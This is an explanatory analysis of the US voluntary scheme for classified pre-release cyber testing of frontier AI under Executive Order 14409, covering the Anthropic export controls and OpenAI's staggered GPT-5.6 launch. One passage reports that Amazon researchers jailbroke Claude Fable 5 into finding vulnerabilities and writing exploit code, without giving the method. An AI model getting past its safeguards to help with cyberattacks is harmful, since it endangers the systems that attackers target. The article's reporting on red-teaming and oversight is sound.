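# Can voluntary government testing of frontier AI before release work when its standards are classified?

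## What the American testing scheme is and how it works

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), creating a voluntary scheme under which AI developers can give the United States government their most capable models for testing before release. The scheme addresses only the use of AI to break into or damage computer systems, and it applies only to models above a certain level of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, sets that level. The government keeps both the threshold and the measuring process classified. A second document, the voluntary framework, contains the terms on which a developer hands over a model. The order does not make that document secret, but the White House has not published it.

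### Models, evaluations and pre-deployment testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were frontier models when they appeared in 2026. A model can lose that status a year after its release because newer models are more capable.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. They write a set of tasks, connect the model to the tools the tasks require, let it attempt each task several times and count the successes. In a cyber evaluation, the model might be given a piece of software and asked to find a flaw in it and write code that exploits the flaw. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method, and a threshold is the score that triggers a further step, such as a closer review.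 Suppose a benchmark had 100 tasks and a threshold of 60 (invented numbers, since the American ones are secret). A few lucky attempts could make the difference between 58 successes, which would not trigger the review, and 61, which would.

Scoring methods also matter. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that older methods check only the end result, such as whether an AI agent booked the right flight. Testers who look no further miss any serious mistakes the agent made along the way.

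Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and may run filters that block others. Evaluators usually want to know what a model could do for someone who got past these safeguards, so developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. A high score on such a version does not prove that the product on sale is dangerous, because its safeguards may hold. Testers may also underestimate what a model can do if they give it poor tools or too little time.

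Pre-deployment testing is testing by someone other than the developer before the model goes to customers or the public. Release usually comes in stages, so "before" is imprecise. The developer's own staff use a model first, sometimes for months. Selected outside organisations may get it next, and general release follows. After general release, a company that sells access through its own servers can still withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them.

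### Four aims

Testing before release can serve four different purposes:

- It can detect dangerous capabilities before people who would misuse them have the model.
- It can change what the developer releases, or when. The developer might add safeguards, restrict the model to vetted customers or wait.
- It can give defenders time. The operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can use an early copy to find and patch holes in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.
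- It can give outsiders grounds for trust. Customers, legislators and foreign governments cannot test the model themselves, but they can lean on a result if they know enough about who tested what, and how.

A scheme may meet one of these aims and fail another. If testers find a serious capability and tell only the developer, they have detected it, but outsiders learn nothing. A government that gets an early copy of the model to power companies has helped defenders, even if its own tests were poor. A careful report published a month after release can earn trust without changing the release.

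American testing of AI models has never combined finding defects, forcing changes and informing buyers in one programme, as car safety testing does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards, according to the Associated Press.

### From company pledges to an executive order

The scheme began in 2023, when leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration on the safe development of their models. That year the Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

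Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2024, giving NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about tests and results, and that they left out the other frontier developers.

In June 2025, after the change of government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI's core work hardly changed, and it continued to evaluate frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

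Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, appeared in April 2026. By early May the press was reporting that it had prompted the White House to consider a *mandatory* review of new models. On 5 May, a day after those reports, NIST announced agreements between CAISI and three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements, so all five developers were now taking part in voluntary testing. Edwards reported that the agreements allow testing before and after release, work in classified settings and participation by evaluators from across the government. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

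The government never imposed the mandatory review. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on a planned order that would create a voluntary framework instead, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Reuters expected Trump to sign the order within days. He signed it on 2 June, and the agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build what he had ordered.

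The government dealt with individual models without waiting for the framework. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June, worked with OpenAI ahead of the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and had access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline. The next day officials went over it in private with invited companies, but they did not release it to the public.

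### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Almost everything the public can check about the procedure is in section 3 of a short White House document, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The section's three subsections cover (a) the benchmark, (b) the framework and (c) the limits of both.

Trump gave the job to three members of his cabinet: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology and, through the Secretary of Commerce, the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, the NIST office that had already done 40 evaluations, so CAISI is included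 only through the consultation with NIST.

*The benchmark.* Under subsection (a), the agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process does not cover biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for. The word "maintain" presumably means that the test will change as frontier models advance, as the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) suggests. The firm also contrasts the secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. The American agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can decide how much to share and with whom.

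*The threshold and the designation.* The same process must produce a threshold, and a model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model". The wording is unclear about what the NSA director decides. The agencies "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated", and "such a determination" belongs to the director, after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the CISA director and others. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold. Cooley took it to mean that the director designates individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis by Mingyan Liu, treats the director as doing both. That is probably how it works in practice, because section 3 gives nobody else the power to designate a model. People disagree about whether one intelligence agency should hold both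 powers.

Subsection (b) requires the agencies to design the framework together with developers. The process begins when a developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer cannot answer this itself because it does not know the threshold unless the agencies choose to disclose it. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer. If the developer never asks, section 3 gives the government no procedure for starting a review itself.

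If the model counts as covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. This access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves their content to the framework. The order also doesn't define "access". A developer might deliver a copy of the model's parameters or provide a connection to its own servers, and the safeguards might be on or off. These choices determine how thorough a test can be, and the public text doesn't specify any of them.

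The developer and the government then jointly choose which trusted partners get the model early, "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order contains no criteria for choosing them. Section 2, on the defence of American networks, suggests who might benefit. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, through which companies and agencies are to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Partners could report flaws they found with an early copy of a model to this clearinghouse.

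Under subsection (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of a model. Section 3 therefore doesn't require a developer to get permission to release a model, before or after the 30 days. But subsection (c) applies only to section 3 and doesn't limit the government's other legal powers. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, for example, came ten days after the order.

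Section 3 does not say what happens if testers find a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a power grid's control systems. It gives no agency the power to delay the release and does not require the developer to fix anything. The agencies do not have to give the developer a report by day 30, or tell the public anything at all. Under section 5, nobody can enforce any part of the order in court, and the agencies have to work with their existing funding. The Congressional Research Service raised further concerns in July that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

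Of the four aims, the order best serves the third, because it has a mechanism for getting models to defenders early and a channel for what they find. It also provides for detection, but the quality of that detection depends on a secret process. Any change to a release requires the developer's consent, and the order gives outsiders no grounds for trust beyond its own publication.

### Two common errors

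Press accounts of the scheme often get two points wrong, and both affect how one judges it.

Under the order, the government's access to models runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service, Cooley and the Federation of American Scientists all read it that way, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the American government ahead of anyone else. Many reports instead count the 30 days back from public release. Forlini, for example, wrote that the labs have "up to 30 days" to submit models before their public release, which also turns the length of the government's access into a submission deadline. The summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) correctly has companies sharing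 previews with the government before models go to the public, but it omits the release to trusted partners in between.

For example, a developer might plan to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April. Under the order, the government can have the model from 30 January. Under the mistaken reading, the government's month would begin on 2 March, a day after the banks and utilities got the model, so the officials who are supposed to help choose those partners would have had no chance to look at it beforehand.

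The order sets thirty days as the maximum period of access, so a developer that grants only a week still complies. The order also sets no minimum interval between the release to partners and the release to the public. Defenders use that interval to patch their systems, and the developer decides its length unless the unpublished framework regulates it.

Only part of the scheme is classified. The order calls the benchmarking process "classified", and the threshold is secret too because that process produces it, but the order does not apply the word to the framework. Axios drew this distinction in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and a White House official did not contest it. The official told Axios that the materials being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

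The benchmark and the program's rules are both secret, and each kind of secrecy needs its own defence. There is an obvious argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fall just short of the threshold, and an attacker could learn which skills the government fears most. Neither point applies to the rules on confidentiality, storage and the choice of partners. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, granted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "there is no good reason to hide how the program works", he told Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell of the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. The second reason is weak, since agencies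 routinely publish drafts.

### What the press has reported of the framework

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the White House briefings of 4 August and spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) confirmed part of it with her own source. The table compares these reports with the public text of the order.

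| Point | Text of EO 14409 | Reported content of the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Models whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold | Closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without a clear definition of either term (Axios, Nolan) |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework, which also disclaims any restriction on open models after their release (Axios) |
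| Version to submit | Models "under development" can come in for a designation | A version as close to public release as possible (Axios, Nolan) |
| Security | Protections required, content left open | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, limits on employees' access (Axios) |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides what counts as covered; no reviewer named | Officials from several offices, with no single agency in charge (Axios, Nolan) |
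| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | No names, and no word on whether foreign governments qualify (Axios) |

If the first row is accurate, the framework and the order define a covered model differently. The order uses a single criterion, cyber capability. The reported definition is narrower in that it excludes all open-weight models, however capable, but possibly wider in that "national security risks" could include biology or chemistry. The two definitions may be consistent if the classified threshold determines which models are covered and the reported wording only describes the results. No one outside the process can tell, including a second-tier company unsure whether its model is "state-of-the-art". Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to stay outside the framework.

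The reported preference for testing near-final versions makes the results more accurate but gives them less influence over the release. An early checkpoint, a snapshot of a model part-way through training, may behave quite differently from the product, so testing it can overstate or understate the product's risks. A launch-ready version avoids this problem, but by then the developer has usually fixed its launch plans and has the least room to change anything.

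The limit on employees is the least clear item, because Axios did not report whose employees it means. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, who would then have to stop or restrict their use of the unreleased model while the government examined it. That would be a major concession from companies that use such models in their daily work. It would also address a risk that most proposals for regulation overlook, that of companies using a model internally before anyone outside has seen it. The phrase could just as well refer to government employees, in which case it is an ordinary precaution against leaks. The storage rules and access logs make sense on either reading. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would itself attract attackers.

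The accounts also conflict over how much the companies helped write the rules. Axios reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. A day later, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans as saying that these companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports could be true if the final text differed much from the draft. It is also unclear whether the text was final. The White House called it complete, while Forlini described the companies as reviewing a current draft and could not establish whether work on it continued. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, which would make it less new than the secrecy suggests.

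The government has published no list of participants. Nolan wrote that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. By various accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, along with some smaller firms, but attending does not mean that a company submitted a model. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in the programme in late August without naming the companies in it.

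### Changes up to December 2026

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, but according to Mitchell, officials told companies at the briefing that they might add such models later.

Requests for the framework's text have been unsuccessful so far. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the complete framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public a right to federal records (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). According to a court filing of 1 September (Protect Democracy, 2026), the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had not acknowledged the requests, and the Office of the National Cyber Director had not answered an appeal. The White House science office had replied that it could not accept requests as attachments and wanted the request pasted into an email. The framework was still unpublished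 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no report of its publication seems to have appeared by early December.

The framework under EO 14409 is easy to confuse with a newer document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September. Unlike the framework, the accord is public and does not involve government testing. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* summarises its four commitments: controls inside the company to monitor models in training and in use, an internal team to oversee those controls, assessment by an external party, and a board committee that receives the reports. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security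 agreements with companies found the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and accepted deadlines for part of the accord, including an external auditor by 31 December and a first board review by 31 January 2027. These deadlines do not apply to the framework.

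On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. By November the testing centre, CAISI, had been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

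Recent events have made the position of foreign governments a little clearer. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until an American review was over. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If the September reports are right, an ally with its own testing agreements still had to wait for the American review. That fits the sequence in the order, though nobody has said publicly that the order was the reason.

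The scheme may change again soon. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

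## Why developers take part and when they might refuse

No law requires a developer to hand over a model under EO 14409, so each company decides whether testing is worth it. That decision depends on how risky its model is, how much a delay would cost, and what it expects the government to do if it declines.

### What a developer gains and loses

Government testers have expertise that a company can't easily build for itself. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, accepts in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government holds most of the relevant knowledge on some threats, such as foreign attempts to hack AI labs. He accepts this even though he thinks the national-security agencies are badly suited to regulating the labs. A good result also helps a company's reputation. Anthropic told customers in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that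 CAISI's researchers had tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Developers may also take part to avoid losing government contracts. The Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning them. A company sued after an accident could also cite the government's review in its defence, but nobody knows how much that would help. Londoño (2026) asks in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* whether a lab that made a false safety claim and still got the government's approval would be liable for the damage, and the public rules leave the question open. Finally, taking part may protect a company from harsher treatment, such as a ban on its product.

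Delay is the most predictable drawback. Ball points out that a lab recovers, in the few months after release, much of what it spent on training a frontier model, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay shortens that period. Leaks are less likely but could be very expensive. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the intellectual property terms closely before they hand over a model. If testers find a serious problem, the company may also have to fix it, restrict the product or postpone the launch.

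These considerations fit into one inequality. A developer takes part if

G + rH > D + L + pF

On the left, G is the combined value of expert testing, reputation, legal cover and contracts. H is what the company would lose if the government took harsher action against it, and r is how much taking part lowers the probability of that action. On the right, D is the cost of delay, L is the expected cost of leaks, p is the probability that testers find something serious, and F is what such a finding would cost the company.

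Ash and Birch are two invented companies, alike except that Birch's model is much more likely to have a serious problem. All figures below are also invented, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars.

| | Ash | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains from taking part (G) | 40 | 40 |
| Delay (D) | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of leaks (L) | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of a serious finding (p) | 5% | 40% |
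| Cost of a serious finding (F) | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost of a finding (pF) | 5 | 40 |
| **Net result with no outside threat** | **+10** | **−25** |
| Loss from a ban (H) | 200 | 200 |
| Fall in the probability of a ban (r) | 20 points | 20 points |
| Value of avoiding a ban (rH) | 40 | 40 |
| **Net result with the threat** | **+50** | **+15** |

Without a credible threat of a ban, Ash submits its model and Birch doesn't. The reverse would be better for the public, since Birch's model needs testing more. The threat adds 40 to each company's gain from submitting, which is enough to make Birch submit too.

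Birch might join without a threat if it expected to pay for the harm its model did, because testing could reveal a flaw in time to fix it before an accident. If testing saved Birch 30 in expected damages, its gains would rise to 70 and it would come out 5 ahead. The riskier developer therefore has more reason to stay out only when other people bear most of the harm. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where the victims are hospitals and banks and the attack may be hard to trace to a particular model.

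Confidentiality could also lead Birch to take part. Suppose the testers promised to tell only Birch what they found, and this cut the cost of a finding from 100 to 30. Birch's total costs would fall from 65 to 37, and it would take part voluntarily in the full sense, but the public would learn nothing from the test.

The threat of a ban works only if taking part makes a ban less likely. If taking part lowered the probability by 5 percentage points instead of 20, it would be worth only 10 to Birch, and Birch would still refuse. Birch breaks even at 12.5 points. Taking part could even raise the probability, because a government that has tested a model knows more about what is wrong with it. A developer can also limit testing without openly refusing, by granting a week of access instead of 30 days or by coming forward so late that little can change before launch.

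### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed how large H could be. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

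According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped its staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.

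Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring it, with immediate effect, to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

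The Commerce Department calls such a document an "is-informed" letter. It is a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence for something the published rules would let it export freely. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Lutnick claimed two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

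- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the department to put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

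Mayer Brown thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but found no precedent for how Lutnick used these powers. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights (the parameters it learns in training), as controlled technology. Users of the two models reached them over the internet, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software on a server is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power to control remote access. Lutnick had also applied a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries to every foreigner.

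On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to set aside the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has given no technical account to compare with its results. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

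In the government's defense, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. Kessler's account seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers found even the *original* safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both could be true, since a strong safeguard can still leave an unacceptable risk, but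 nobody has published the assessment that would settle the question.

Another explanation is political. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military use of its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his own argument doesn't depend on it. There is too little public evidence to say how much this mattered.

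The controls ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let some American operators of critical infrastructure use it again. On 30 June he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

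By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also set up a programme on the platform HackerOne that rewards people for reporting jailbreaks, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

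Anthropic made larger commitments to the government. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised officials expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff working beside the evaluators. It also promised computing power for government research and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Some of this extended existing work, but the government had more access after the dispute than before it.

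For other developers the case is ambiguous. It showed that the government could take a leading product off the market within hours, so H is large. But the company had already let the government test its safeguards, which suggests that r may be small. A developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating before launch doesn't protect it, and that what counts is how it responds when an official calls. Kessler read the case more conventionally. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway.

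### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had intended to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone at launch, and had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it chose instead to release them to a small group of partners on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company described a process in which it proposed names and officials gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said the government was approving access customer by customer, and called this the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list.

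About 20 partners had access during the preview, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as the officials involved, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. The government then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

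OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and legally it was, because no directive like the one sent to Anthropic forced it to wait. But the review went beyond the order, which doesn't provide for government approval of a general release, and the framework that might have clarified the procedure did not exist until August. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to such a process becoming "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. By OpenAI's assessment, the flagship model, Sol, had not crossed its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

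OpenAI said it agreed because a limited launch was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This implies that refusing might have meant a longer wait, which is the rH term of the inequality. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats it as certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. The dates make this likely, but they don't prove it. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, including wanting to shape the framework that officials were then writing.

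The two cases still give other companies a rough idea of how much business they could lose under a request or a directive. OpenAI accepted the request and lost 13 days of general sales while keeping some customers. Anthropic received a directive, lost all sales of Fable 5 for 18 days, and could not supply Mythos 5 to anyone for the first 14. A developer that expects these alternatives will probably cooperate even if it thinks the review is pointless.

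### Contracts and customers' expectations

Developers can also face pressure to take part without any threat from the Commerce Department. Ropes & Gray sums this up as "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". When most large companies join a voluntary programme, courts, customers and investors may begin to treat joining as part of reasonable care, and a company that stays out would then have to explain why. The firm's example is California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which applies only to companies that sell to the state. A standard written for one purpose can quickly become what the wider market expects.

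Government purchasing could give developers a more direct incentive. An agency could prefer tested models when it awards contracts, or require testing. The guidance that CISA is to prepare for hospitals, banks and utilities might have a similar effect if it recommended tested models. Levi and colleagues advise developers and critical infrastructure companies to watch for that guidance. They expect the government to take a significant interest in any company whose model might count as covered, even though the order has no penalty for not taking part.

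Both law firms were forecasting in June, before the framework existed. Their prediction about private customers now looks doubtful, because a bank can't prefer a tested model unless it knows which models the government has tested, and the government has not published a list of participants. Ball expects similar pressure from customers under a different scheme, in which private bodies would certify AI labs. He predicts that few large corporations, and none in regulated industries, would buy from an uncertified lab, and that such a lab would struggle to get insurance. That pressure depends on certificates being public. Secrecy removes most of it from the American scheme and leaves the government, which knows who took part, as the main customer able to act on the information.

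The government has already used its purchasing power against a developer. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. That dispute was about military use of the models, not testing, but other developers have almost certainly noticed that a company can lose customers as well as contracts over a dispute with one department.

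### Useful pressure or a licence in disguise

Pressure may be what makes the voluntary scheme work. Without it, Birch would stay out and the government would test mainly the models that need testing least. Events in the summer of 2026 give this view some support. After the controls, Anthropic promised wider access, OpenAI held back a launch, and Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The controls may not have caused these steps, because all three companies already had testing agreements with CAISI. Still, the benefits of testing alone don't easily explain why OpenAI changed its plan at the government's request.

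People who hold this view can also point out that the danger is real. Ball, a harsh critic of how the administration acted, calls the underlying concerns serious. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. Officials also had few gentler options, since even a purely voluntary order was hard to issue. In May, the White House called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some invited executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

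Critics draw the opposite conclusion, that the government has created a licence without the protections a licence carries. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, and an essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute because the courts would have stopped it. Critics think officials got the same result by other means. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, called the export controls "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI" and in the centralisation of control over advanced computing. He partly blamed Anthropic, which in his view had long invited far-reaching controls. Thierer prefers the traditional American approach to technology policy, which he told Encode AI has mostly been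 to respond to harm after it occurs instead of requiring approval beforehand.

The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some respects than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, which it also dislikes as a model for AI. A licensing agency works under a law that defines its powers. It must tie its decisions to specific risks and explain them publicly, and applicants can challenge those decisions. Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. It had no published criterion to meet, the directive took effect on arrival, and the letter left out the technical grounds. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the officials who had imposed them.

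OpenAI was in some ways even less protected, because it had received only a request. Legion LegalTech could at least ask a court to set aside Lutnick's directive. When a company agrees to a request, even under strong pressure, there may be no order for a court to review.

This criticism comes from across the political spectrum. AEI, a conservative think tank, writes of an "ad hoc licensing regime". Brookings describes the shutdown of Anthropic's models as a "kill switch" and wants Congress to hold the export-control power to the same standards as other AI rules. The Center for American Progress, on the centre-left, worries about favouritism in the choice of early partners. No public rule would stop an administration from giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and withholding it from the Democratic one. The James Madison Institute fears that officials who control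 a release can extract concessions from the developer. There is no evidence that officials did this with GPT-5.6, but Altman confirmed at its launch that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. With a stake, the government would have a financial interest in the developer's profits while deciding when it may sell.

Some of the critics' claims go beyond the evidence. The Cato commentary concludes from the Fable case that companies that don't submit to testing will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic *had* submitted. Ball predicted in June that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard, but it approved GPT-5.6 within two weeks, before it had finished the framework. A licensing requirement normally covers everyone in a trade, whereas the government singled out particular models from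 two companies it could easily reach.

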